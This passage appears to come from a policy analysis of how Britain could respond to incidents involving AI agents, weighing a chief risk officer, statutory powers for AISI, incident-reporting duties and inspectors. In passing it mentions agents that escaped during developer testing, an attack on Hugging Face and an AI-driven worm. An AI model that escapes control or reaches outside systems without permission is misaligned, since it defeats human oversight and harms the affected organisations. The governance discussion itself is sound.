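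The Cabinet Office, which houses both AISI and the COBR Directorate, is the strongest candidate to lead the response. It would need staff who understand agents and can work through the night, and would have to find them while also trying to spread AI through public services. Other departments might also prepare less if they thought the Cabinet Office was handling the problem. Whoever led the response, the energy department would still have to know how to keep a power station running with an agent loose in its network.

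A House of Lords committee proposed a government chief risk officer in its 2021 report on extreme risks. The officer could compare the AI risk register with the national assessment, notice that loss of control appears in one but has no public owner in the other, and press ministers to choose a department. This would help with a risk that several departments can each plausibly leave to another. The officer would be much less useful during an attack, when consulting another senior person could slow the response. The role would also depend on the Prime Minister's support, and an officer without staff or influence over budgets might be unable to get anyone to fill the gaps they correctly identified.

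Putting AISI on a statutory footing has wider support, but the usual proposal would have done little in these cases. The agents escaped while OpenAI was testing its own systems, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so a law that let AISI test models before their release in Britain might have applied too late. AISI would have needed the power to obtain records and question staff after an incident, much as air accident investigators can. Companies might then be more guarded with AISI's scientists in ordinary tests, and an American developer could contest an order to cooperate.

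Mandatory incident reports would address the delays most directly, but only partly. If the law had given OpenAI three days to notify Services Australia after finding the breach, the 29 days between discovery and the email would have fallen to 3, and the total delay from 92 days to about 66. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach, so a reporting duty would work much better with a duty to monitor agents while they run. The reporting duty would also have to cover victims, because Hugging Face knew about the breach of its systems before the developer did.

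The reporting threshold is harder to set. California's was too high to cover the year's best-known case, but a low one could leave officials with too many trivial reports. OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs. If one run in a million contained a near miss, each billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. Officials could ask for a short monthly summary of minor cases and an immediate report when an agent reaches an outside system without permission.

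Developers might also look less carefully if they had to report whatever they found. Protection from legal action would reduce that temptation. The American task force has discussed similar protection for banks, energy firms and other critical infrastructure, so that they can disclose attacks and weaknesses. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies that exchange information about threats, but Constantin reported in November that it was due to expire in December. Extending such protection to AI developers might make it harder for people harmed by an agent to get compensation.

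A reporting rule limited to frontier developers would miss other agents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite an experiment at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models powered a worm that adapted as it spread. No frontier company would have been monitoring those models, so whoever used them or suffered the attack would have to report it. The duty would then fall on many small organisations that don't know how to recognise an AI incident.

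A law would need people to enforce it. In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until the government appointed inspectors in 1833. At first, there were four inspectors for thousands of mills. The White House has announced no inspectors or penalties for its reporting demand, and Britain would need specialists to review near-miss reports and tell harmless errors from early signs of something worse. Many of those specialists already work at AISI, which would have to do less testing if it lent them out.

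Someone would also have to be on duty to read the reports. OpenAI's email was in the Services Australia inbox for almost 36 hours before anyone saw it on a Friday afternoon. The team began checking on Monday whether the flaw was real.
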